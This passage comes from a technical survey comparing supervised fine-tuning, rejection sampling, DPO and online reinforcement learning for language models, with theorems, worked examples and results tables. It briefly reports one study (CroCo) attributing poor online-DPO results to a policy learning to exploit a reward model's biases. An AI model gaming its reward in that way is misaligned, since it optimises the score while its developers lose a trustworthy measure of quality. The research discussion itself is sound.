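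If a developer draws a new batch after every update, the identity holds at each step and filtered SFT is REINFORCE for the whole run. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that RAFT, which regularly draws new answers and trains only on the good ones, was competitive with GRPO and PPO. At the other extreme, a single round of RFT may make thousands of updates after sampling once, and the identity holds only for the first.

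Some researchers who use the connection limit it in similar ways. Zhu, Xie and colleagues state that their method, which applies PPO's clipping to fixed demonstrations, is not policy-gradient RL. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* replaces the policy's successful answers with an expert's answer and acknowledges that the resulting formula is not an algebraic identity. SFT can immediately raise the likelihood of an expert solution that the policy would almost never write, while REINFORCE would first need the policy to produce it.

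## The case that reinforcement learning adds something

SFT can teach a model to give answers that it would otherwise almost never write, which can do harm when the answer is a fact that the model never learned. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument for RL in a 2023 talk, and Goldberg (2023) developed it in an essay.

### Facts the model does not know

One of Schulman's examples, as The Decoder reported, is a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model learned the title during pre-training, SFT on the question and its answer teaches it to state what it has learned. If it did not, SFT still raises the likelihood of the title. The model may only memorize the pair, which does little harm or good. But if it generalizes, it learns to give definite answers even when it has not learned the facts. The people who write the training data cannot prevent this,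 because they do not know which facts the model has learned.

Training on a stronger model's answers causes the same problem. Goldberg points out that a smaller model trained on GPT's answers may learn to make up facts, because some of those answers contain facts that only GPT had learned, and may also learn to decline questions that it could answer but GPT could not.

RL scores answers that the model itself generates. Invented answers are usually wrong, so the model can learn to abstain if the reward scores wrong answers below abstentions. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − c(1−p) on average, which is better than abstaining only if p > c/(1+c). This threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward has c = 0, which encourages guessing because a wrong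 answer scores no worse than abstaining. *TruthRL* uses a reward that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions, and reports fewer wrong answers on several question-answering benchmarks.

If a model never outputs "I don't know", RL has no abstentions to reward, so Goldberg suggests starting with some SFT on examples of abstaining. Schulman similarly said that imitation can teach a model how to express uncertainty and RL can teach it when to do so. He doubted that OpenAI's reward model at the time was good enough for this, because it predicted which of two answers people would prefer but didn't effectively measure how much better one was, and the annotators sometimes lacked the information to check a claim.

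Goldberg writes that his argument "provably holds", but he gives no formal proof, and the harm he describes depends on how a network generalizes from facts it did not know. His argument also does not require a policy gradient. Suppose a model says "I don't know" 10% of the time whatever the question. On a familiar question it is right 80% of the time and wrong 10%. On an unfamiliar one it is right 1% of the time and wrong 89%. If a developer discards only the wrong answers, the remaining responses are 89% correct answers and 11% abstentions for the familiar question, and 9% correct answers and 91% abstentions for the unfamiliar one. SFT on these responses would teach the model when to abstain. The filter has to accept abstentions, because keeping only correct answers would train the model to guess.

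Goldberg would call this procedure RL, because he applies the term to any method that uses an external scoring function. His argument therefore supports scoring the model's own answers, which RFT can do while training with a supervised loss.

### Why a reward model should add nothing

DPO already learns from human judgements, so a case for RL over DPO needs a different argument. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why two-stage training, which fits a reward model to human comparisons and then optimizes the policy on its own samples, usually beats training the policy directly on the same comparisons. This is puzzling because the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that nothing computed from a dataset can contain more information about its source than the dataset does. The reward model's labels on new answers therefore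 add no information about people's preferences beyond what the comparisons and the pretrained model contain, and DPO has access to both.

The usual argument for interaction in RL is that a robot that practises can see its own mistakes and learn to recover from them. This argument is less convincing for language models because, as Swamy and colleagues note, they normally cannot delete a token.

They also prove that, under idealized conditions, the two approaches have the same optimal policies. The theorem assumes that the reward model can express exactly the reward functions, log π(y|x), that the policies π define, and that both training stages reach their optimum. Its simplest version replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy, H(π).

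1. Reward-model training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss over the available reward functions. Offline training minimizes the same loss with log π(y|x) as the reward. The functions and the loss are the same, so a best-fitting reward r̂ equals log π̂ for some best-fitting policy π̂.
2. RL then maximizes E[r̂(x,y)] + H(π), which equals E[log π̂(y|x) − log π(y|x)], or −KL(π‖π̂). The maximum is at π = π̂.

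The RL stage thus returns a policy that offline training could have found directly. By the same reasoning, DPO and KL-regularized RL with a reference model have the same optima, but here the argument also requires that the network can represent the policies that would be optimal if any policy were allowed. The one-parameter policy in Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample does not meet this requirement.

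The theorem holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover. When the comparisons leave some answers out, many policies can be optimal. The theorem shows that the two methods have the same set of optimal policies, but it does not determine which one each method reaches, so they can still produce different models.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for SPIN, a 2024 method that treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and a sample from the current model as the rejected one. In a version with a linear loss, the expected update is exactly that of SFT. On-policy samples and negative gradients have no average effect in this version because no judge distinguishes good samples from bad. The term for the rejected samples gives them all the same reward, so it averages to zero, as a baseline does.

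### The test on summaries

To see where practice departs from the theorem, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarize forum posts. The offline arm used DPO on human comparisons of summaries. For the online arm, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy and applied the DPO loss to the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest. Both arms used the same loss and hyperparameters, so a difference between PPO and DPO could not explain the result.

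A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the following win rates, each averaged over three training runs. The win rate is the share of posts for which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
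| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the SFT model beats offline DPO by about six points in win rate with the same number of updates. A second pass over the human comparisons closes less than half of that gap for the smaller model. The tests used 600 posts, which gives each win rate a sampling error of roughly two points, so the difference between 60.8% and 59.4% means little. The earlier version of the paper reported a larger gap of 10 to 12 points in experiments that varied the amount of training data. In that version, a round of online DPO also improved the offline DPO model on the regularized likelihood of the data, so the gain was not specific to GPT-4o as the judge.

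"Online" has a limited meaning here. The researchers sampled all the summaries once, from the model that round started with, and did not sample again as the policy changed. The experiment is less like PPO than like a single round of RFT that also trains on the worst answers.

### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues doubt

The simplest explanation for any advantage of reinforcement learning is that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model's labels contain no new human judgement, and that someone with the reward model could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling. But the data-processing inequality limits the information that samples can add, not how much they can reduce the computation needed to find a good policy. Samples could make training easier, just as filling in extra cells of a Sudoku with a unique solution makes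 that solution easier to find without adding information.

To test this, they added posts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the prompts for online DPO. The additional, redundant samples barely changed win rates, which rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. The original samples might still have made the search easier, leaving little for additional ones to contribute.

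Another explanation for the gap is that DPO holds the policy less closely to the reference model than RL does, because its loss has no term for answers outside the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they cite earlier work in which adding an explicit reverse KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap. They also note that some offline methods do well without a reference model. Their third objection, that both arms of their own experiment used the same regularizer, is weaker because the same formula constrains different answers when the dataset changes, and the proposed explanation rests on that difference.

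Swamy and colleagues found evidence against one explanation for the online advantage, that reward models make better use of diverse data than policies do. In the original data, people had compared summaries from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the winner. With 1.4 billion parameters, online DPO still did better, reaching 58.8% when started from the SFT model and 65.2% when started from the offline DPO model, compared with 56.8% for offline DPO.

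These figures also suggest that sampling may matter. When the SFT model wrote the offline pairs, the advantage of online DPO from that model over offline DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues expected online and offline DPO to perform similarly in this case, because online DPO only relabels samples from the same model. But if the learned judge were the main source of the benefit, its labels should have helped here too. The labeller also changed from people to GPT-4o, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The large gain came in the next round, which used fresh samples from an improved policy and also made that policy the new reference model.

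Finally, reward models may generalize better than policies to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues tested three ways of scoring answers on held-out human comparisons, where chance is 0.5. An ordinary reward model scored 0.593 with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.610 with 2.8 billion. DPO's implicit reward scored 0.526 and 0.545 at those sizes, and the log-probability of a policy trained without a reference model scored 0.567 and 0.598.

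The scores measure likelihood, which depends on the size of the margins as well as on which summary ranks higher. The ordinary reward models also used ten times the learning rate of the others, which may have affected the margins. Best-of-n selection is a better test because it uses only the ranking. As n grew towards 25, the order of the win rates matched that of the likelihoods.

Swamy and colleagues cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, as evidence of a similar pattern in visual reasoning. When SFT is compared with RL, the training answers can differ as well as the method, so a difference in generalization would not by itself show that a better judge was the cause. The judge did generalize better in the summarization experiment, but that result does not explain why it would, given the same comparisons and the same starting checkpoint.

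### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward is a simpler function than the policy that maximizes it, a difference they call a generation-verification gap. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every junction. Learning a good reward may therefore take far fewer comparisons between successful and failed routes than learning a good policy.

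It is less obvious that a judge needs less data than a policy when both are language models, because developers often build them from the same network. If the two networks can express equally many functions, the number of functions gives no reason to expect the judge to need less data. Swamy and colleagues add the assumption that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones, even when the network is large enough to express both. Under this assumption, reward-model training tends to find a simple judge. The RL stage then optimizes a policy for that judge, so the whole procedure searches only among policies that are optimal for simple judges.

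A further theorem shows that if reward-model training is limited to a set of simple rewards, and the network can represent the optimal policy for each, two-stage training gives the same result as maximizing the likelihood of the comparisons over only those optimal policies. Learning theorists call such a restricted search proper learning, and a search over a larger class than necessary improper learning. Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to impose the restriction on DPO directly.

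This account is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the judge adds no extra information about preferences. The advantage comes from an assumption about which explanations of the data are plausible, and that assumption helps only if people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule.

DPO also fits a reward, so it might seem able to exploit the same simplicity. But its reward has to take the form of token probabilities, and each of these depends on everything that could follow. Take answers of two tokens, each a or b, with rewards of 1 for aa, 1 for ab, 2 for ba and 0 for bb. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the value of starting with a token is the logarithm of the sum of e^r over its completions:

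Q(a) = log(e¹ + e¹) = 1.69, and Q(b) = log(e² + e⁰) = 2.13.

The optimal policy therefore starts with b 61% of the time, although the average reward after either first token is 1. A judge can score each finished answer separately, whereas the policy's first choice has to account for every possible completion. The summaries in the experiments could have up to 53 tokens, so the number of possible completions was enormous. RL converts the judge's scores into these token-level choices. Swamy and colleagues argue that DPO tries to learn the policy, the more complicated function, directly from human comparisons.

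They infer that judging summaries is comparatively simple from an experiment with different model sizes. A reward model much smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter policy selected summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. Using a reward model much larger than the 1.4-billion-parameter policy did not noticeably improve results, but using a larger policy did. These results are consistent with judging being simple, but noisy or scarce comparisons could also keep a larger reward model from doing better.

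### Removing the difference

If this account is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging an output is no easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, making the policy simpler in one experiment and the reward more complicated in another.

In the first experiment, the model had to summarize each post in two words. With so few tokens, there is little to plan, and the policy follows almost directly from the reward for each answer. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. The win rate was 6.3% after SFT, 21.9% after offline DPO and 23.2% after a further round of online DPO. The online round added 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for full summaries, even though a win rate near 22% left plenty of room for improvement.

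The second experiment rewarded ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary. To judge summaries well, a model would need to know the reference for each post, which it could not see. If it knew the reference, it could write it out, so judging would be about as hard as writing. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a further round of online DPO brought no benefit, scoring 0.352. The score could still rise slightly, since a second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358.

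Both outcomes match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of the good answers and sampling adds less. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that is not given the reference is likely to be inaccurate, and almost any theory would predict poor results from online training with an inaccurate reward model. The offline pairs in that experiment were also the best and worst of 25 samples from the SFT model, so the offline arm already used much of the online method.

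Varying the amount of data is another way to test the account. With unlimited comparisons, offline training should eventually learn the complicated policy too, and reinforcement learning's advantage should disappear. In the earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the dataset and found a roughly constant gap. They suggest that the available comparisons are far too few to determine the policy, and that the reward models may become more complicated as data increase. Both suggestions are plausible, but they make the account consistent with either a constant or a shrinking gap, so this experiment tests it only weakly.

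### What the account leaves open

These experiments did not directly measure the complexity of a reward model or a policy. Swamy and colleagues suggest that interpretability research, which studies the computations inside networks, could do so. The evidence that the reward model is simple is so far mostly indirect, based on the effects its simplicity would have, and comes from one main task and models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. The account also predicts that RL has a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations of many turns or work with tools, but the experiments did not test this.

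The design also does not separate the effect of the labeller from the effect of the sampling. The online arm changed who wrote the summaries, who labelled them and how much the two summaries in each pair differed, since the best and worst of 25 usually differ more than two arbitrary summaries. A cleaner test would use the same reward model to label another model's summaries and the policy's own, then compare the results of training on each set. If the reward model's simplicity were enough to explain the improvement, training on either set should beat DPO with human labels, provided the other model's summaries covered the good answers.

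A simple reward model can also be a disadvantage. If people's combined preferences are cyclic, limiting the search to policies that suit a Bradley-Terry reward could exclude better policies. Swamy and colleagues recommend research on judges that compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one.

The puzzle does not arise in the same form for mathematics and programming. Checking a new solution with a program adds information that the original demonstrations did not contain, so the resulting labels are not redundant under the data-processing argument. Goldberg's scorer also adds information, because marking the model's answers right or wrong shows which facts the model has learned.

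### Whether filtered SFT would share the benefit

If reinforcement learning's advantage comes from using a simple learned reward model, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) with the same reward model should share much of it. Human comparisons are expensive, but once developers have a reward model, they can use it to label as many samples as they can generate. This can supply the large amount of data that the policy may still need. RFT is one way to train the policy with these labels, since it fine-tunes on the highest-scoring of n samples for each prompt.

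Best-of-n selection supports part of this inference. Swamy and colleagues found that using a learned reward model to choose among a policy's summaries raised the win rate without further training the policy. Selecting with DPO's own implicit reward also helped, though a separate reward model ranked the summaries much better. They did not test whether SFT on the selected summaries would train this improvement into the policy.

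Supervised fine-tuning on winning samples could lose some of the gain, since it did worse than another way of matching the same target in Sessa and colleagues' experiment.

The online arm in Swamy and colleagues' experiments already used a supervised loss, and the reward model was used only to choose each pair. The online arm's measured advantage over offline DPO therefore did not require a policy gradient or numerical rewards in the policy's loss. RFT would keep the reward model and the policy's own samples but drop the rejected summaries, so its result would also depend on how much those summaries contribute.

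## The case for sampling from the current model

Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage of online training to the scorer, while other researchers give more credit to training on the policy's own answers. As a policy trains, it begins to produce answers that a fixed dataset does not contain. Sampling from the current policy lets the scorer rate these new answers, so that training can correct them.

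### How a policy outruns its data

Suppose a model writes short, medium and long summaries of a post with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A small dataset compares only short summaries with medium ones, and annotators prefer the medium ones 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of one point. Suppose the network controls length with a single parameter, so any change that favours medium over short favours long over medium by the same factor. At β = 0.25, DPO produces the following policy.

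| Summary | Reference probability | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.49 | 0.006 |
| Medium | 0.49 | 0.308 |
| Long | 0.02 | 0.686 |

The policy now writes long summaries more than two thirds of the time, although no annotator judged one. The DPO loss is the same whether readers would give these summaries a reward of 2 or −1. If the reward is 2, the policy is exactly π*, the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. If it is −1, the expected reward has fallen from 0.47 to −0.38.

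If both answers come from the reference model, 4% of pairs compare a long summary with a shorter one, compared with 43% if both come from the new policy. A judge who dislikes long summaries would therefore often choose the shorter one in pairs from the new policy, and these choices would start to reduce the share of long summaries well before it reached 69%.

This works only if the judge evaluates long summaries correctly. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons may also have learned that longer is better, and would then give the new answers high scores. Programs that check solutions and people who label the new samples do not have this weakness.

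Fresh samples have another use that needs no judge, since developers can estimate the reverse KL divergence from them.

### The coverage argument

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) build a theory on this second use in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that annotators compare answers sampled from the reference model, and ask which answers the data must cover to guarantee that a method comes close to π*.

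Global coverage requires a constant C such that, for every policy π and every answer,

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C.

If the policies include one that always gives y, for every possible answer y to a prompt, the reference model must give each answer a probability of at least 1/C. Probabilities sum to one, so the prompt can have at most C possible answers. C must therefore be enormous for all but very short texts.

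Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. RL with a reverse KL penalty stays within such a limit. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the trained policy must do at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference model does, so its penalty cannot exceed the reward it gained:

β·KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R.

Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. Song and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C·√ε, where C is the global constant for DPO and the local constant for RL. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

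They also prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage. In a variant of the example above, the reference model writes short and medium summaries half the time each and never writes long ones. If short summaries have reward 0, medium ones have reward 1, and β = 1, then π* writes short summaries with probability 0.27, medium ones with probability 0.73, and never writes long ones. Long summaries are never compared, like answer B earlier, so a policy that writes them 90% of the time but keeps the same ratio of medium to short also minimizes the DPO loss. That policy's reverse KL is infinite, so its penalized objective is minus infinity.

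Song and colleagues assume in their proof that the implicit rewards are nearly exact on the covered answers, including the constant that normally cancels. This rules out the objection that this policy gets the size of the rewards badly wrong. If both rewards are too low by 0.1, the covered answers have a total probability of e^(−0.1/β) and the long summary gets the rest, which is 10% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1.

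The proof shows that such policies exist among those that fit the data, but not that training finds them. A table of logits would leave the long summary at zero. Real networks lack this protection, but they give every possible answer some probability, so their KL divergence is finite.

The guarantee for RL can also be weak. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, which allows a policy to always give the same answer, even one that the reference model would write once in 485 million attempts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can still permit exponentially large errors.

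The theory suggests a fix that needs no new preference labels. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a reverse KL penalty, estimated from samples drawn from the current model. On forum-post summaries, it raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The 1.4-billion-parameter model improved from 42.2% to 46.4%, but this gain is less certain because results varied by about 2.5 points between runs.

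HyPO still fell short of PPO's published results, so controlling the KL divergence does not explain all of the benefit of online training. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may generalize better, an explanation that Swamy and colleagues tested the following year.

Extrapolation beyond the data can also help. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers described by 16 shared features, with preference data comparing only the first 50. Both DPO and online RL raised the probability of the best answer, which was outside the data, while the average log-probability of preferred answers in the data fell. When they removed the shared features, DPO raised the probability of unseen answers regardless of their quality.

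### Online and offline training at equal KL

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the main early test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters to relabel four public datasets on summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online arm used the labels to train another preference model, the same size as the policy, which then judged pairs of answers sampled from the current policy. Both arms used the IPO loss, which aims for a fixed margin between two answers.

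Tang and colleagues compared the online and offline arms at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. In both, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from that model, because each arm optimized an imperfect stand-in for the large preference model. At a given divergence, online training generally did better. Its peak was higher on all four datasets, by a wide margin on summarization and helpfulness and a narrow one on the other two. The offline arm had the advantage in tuning, since the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for the online arm. They did not equalize computation, and online training needs more of it.

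They then tested several explanations for the gap. To see whether the online arm had just seen a wider range of answers, they saved all its pairs and trained a new policy on them in random order. Training in the original order would have reproduced the online run, but training in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat data, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples can be slightly out of date.

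This result is consistent with the coverage theorem. The saved pairs cover answers that the online policy gave at some point during training. A policy that trains on them in a different order makes different mistakes, and the dataset may not contain those mistakes.

Better data did not close the gap between offline and online training either. When the final online policy generated both answers in each pair, offline training produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the one that generated the data. Pairing answers from an early and a late online policy, which differed more in quality, did not solve the problem. Offline training did better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. Training starts from that model, so these pairs resemble the ones sampled in the first steps of an online run.

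The gap with online training narrowed slowly as policies grew. With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, training on shuffled online data came closer to the online result on two of the three tasks tested, but training on ordinary offline data still lagged.

Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with SFT on the better answer of each pair, which is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with two samples. Online training still beat offline training on most datasets, but shuffled online data now matched it, so coverage was enough for this loss. The order of the samples mattered under IPO, which also compares each better answer with the worse one.

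### Good classifiers that write worse answers

IPO and DPO train a policy to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Tang and colleagues found that online policies generated better answers than offline policies despite being worse at this classification. On the original pairs, offline policies classified 60% to 70% correctly, while online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated.

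Likelihood displacement, in which the ranking of a pair improves while both answers lose probability to others, helps to explain this. Those other answers may be worse than both. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the likelihood of preferred answers fell most in offline training. An online policy trains on its own likely answers, which offline training can leave out. Its pairs also keep changing, so it never becomes good at classifying one fixed set.

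The separate preference model was a better classifier than either policy, which supports the view that the judge matters. But the comparison is confounded, because the preference model reads both answers together while a policy scores each one separately. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that an explicit preference model fits held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit one. It proposes passing the explicit model's information to an offline policy without generating new data. If this closed the whole gap between offline and iterative alignment, fresh samples would be unnecessary.

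### The same loss with fresh and fixed pairs

Guo and colleagues made the first direct comparison of online and offline DPO, training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a much larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. Human raters preferred the online model's summaries 64% of the time and the offline model's 8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Online training also clearly beat offline training on helpfulness and harmlessness, and when two other pairwise losses replaced DPO's. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

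These figures probably overstate the value of sampling. Humans labeled the offline pairs, but a large language model labeled the online pairs. The model's labels may have been more consistent, and they added knowledge that the offline arm never received.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 study from Meta, removes this difference. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the current policy replaced the model that writes the answers. The offline arm used answers from the starting model. In every arm, a program judged mathematics answers and a single reward model judged answers to general requests. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests judged by GPT-4o.

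| Answers come from | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Starting model only (offline) | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Policy refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Policy refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Current policy at every step | 58.7% | 62.8% |

The gap that Tang and colleagues found in small models therefore also appears in a model ten times as large, with the same judge in both arms. The mathematics results are especially hard to explain by a simple reward model, since neither arm had to learn the reward. In mathematics, refreshing the samples every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them every step, so not every update needed new samples. The 100-step schedule was unstable on general requests, where it meant about three passes through the prompts between refreshes. Some runs also updated the reference model along with the policy,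 which loosens the KL penalty, so fresh answers may not account for all of the improvement.

More recent results are mixed. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, using the same reward model for both and testing on Danish tasks. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and held it there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. The flat score is consistent with that explanation, but it could also mean that the training settings suited offline DPO better.

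*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a similar reversal for a variant of DPO in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters labels answers for one with 3 billion. Offline training did consistently better because its pairs resembled the small annotator's training data. The paper concludes that online training may need an annotator that developers keep updating. Tang and colleagues had already found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data. Fresh samples expose the policy's new mistakes, but the judge is also less accurate on samples unlike those it was trained on.

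### The quality of the preferred answers

A policy's own samples contain only what it can already write. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that good preferred answers matter more than on-policy pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts, each with five answers that a reward model had graded from best to worst. Before DPO, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

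| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the preferred answer added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one changed the result by at most 2.9 points. Plain SFT on the best answers reached 35.8%, so most of the gain did not require comparing them with rejected ones. Many of these answers came from other models, and training on them taught the policy things that might never have appeared in its own samples.

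Pan and colleagues support this with a formula for the DPO optimum. If preferred answers come from a distribution π_w and rejected ones independently from π_l, then

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·(π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

When β = 1 and the reference model writes the rejected answers, DPO's optimum is π_w, the distribution of preferred answers. At the smaller values of β that developers use, the optimum can be much better than the preferred answers, so the result for β = 1 does not show that DPO can hardly improve on them. Suppose 60% of the preferred answers are correct, compared with 50% of the rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's. The optimal model is then correct 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

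The formula helps reconcile these results with those of Tang and colleagues, who saw no benefit from better data. When one strong policy writes both answers, π_w and π_l are similar, so their ratio provides little training signal, however good the answers are. The formula does not explain why pairing answers from an early and a late policy also failed to help, since those policies did differ. Distance from the starting model is a more plausible reason for that failure.

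Another of their theorems is that DPO leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if the data never include it. This cannot hold in general, because probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example, where the data compared only A and C, the probability of B rose from 0.40 to 0.47.

Pan and colleagues also study a form of online DPO in which the preferred answers stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. For small β, its gradient is approximately that of SFT on the preferred answers plus a KL penalty. While the implicit rewards are close to zero, every pair has nearly the same weight, so the terms for the policy's own samples average to roughly zero. In their experiments, this method reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for continued SFT. *CroCo* cites Pan and colleagues' theorem to support its account of online DPO, but the theorem does not apply when the policy also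 generates the preferred answers, as in Guo and colleagues' method.

Their test of on-policy data was narrow, replacing only 10% or 20% of the data with pairs whose rejected answer came from the policy. With the best preferred answers, the win rate rose from 34.5% to about 39%, a larger gain than any change in the quality of the rejected answer had produced. With low-quality preferred answers, it rose by less than two points. They did not try larger shares, because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data made training unstable.

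*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that online DPO beat offline DPO on all five of its quality measures, by 3 to 19 points. SFT on the preferred images alone worked better with the fixed dataset, mainly because its images were better than those the model could generate quickly during training.

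## The case for negative examples

A policy that samples its own answers produces failures as well as successes. RFT discards the failures, while DPO and policy gradients with a baseline make them less likely. If RL's advantage comes from training against failures, a supervised method that trains only on good answers will miss it, however good those answers are.

### Pushing wrong answers down and right answers up

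Probabilities sum to one, so lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the total probability of the others. In a policy with one logit per answer, a gradient step of size η that lowers the log-likelihood of a wrong answer y⁻ reduces its logit by η(1 − π(y⁻)) and raises the logit of every other answer v by η·π(v), so the logits of already likely answers rise most. An SFT step on a right answer has the opposite signs. It raises the logit of the sampled answer and lowers the logits of all the others, including right answers that the model did not sample.

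Suppose again that B and C pass in the three-answer example and A fails. One step with η = 1 has these effects:

| Answer | Passes | Before | After pushing B up | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.500 | 0.270 | 0.300 |
| B | Yes | 0.400 | 0.649 | 0.591 |
| C | Yes | 0.100 | 0.081 | 0.109 |

Training on B makes C less likely, although C is also right. Pushing A down makes both right answers more likely, but not evenly. B is four times as likely as C and gains twenty times as much probability. In a small step, another answer v gains only if

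π(v) + π(y⁻) > Σ_u π(u)²,

where the sum runs over all answers and equals 0.42 here. When one answer dominates, the sum approaches 1, and an unlikely answer can lose probability even though training pushed down a different one.

Training only on right answers and training only on wrong ones give the same update when averaged over fresh samples, because lowering the total probability of the wrong answers raises that of the right ones by the same amount. This is the baseline argument in another form. Any difference between the two must come from small samples, repeated updates on one batch, or the optimizer. On prompts the model always solves, positive-only training still makes updates while negative-only training makes none. The reverse is true on prompts it never solves.

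### Training on one kind of answer

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, ran both kinds of training on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems. The model sampled eight answers to each problem, and training used either only the right ones or only the wrong ones. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

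| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

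Negative-only training, which updates the model only on wrong answers, raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points. Positive-only training did almost as well with one attempt per problem, but with four or more attempts it solved fewer MATH problems than the untrained model. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, so the gaps at 256 attempts on those tests are only a few problems each, and the MATH results are more reliable.

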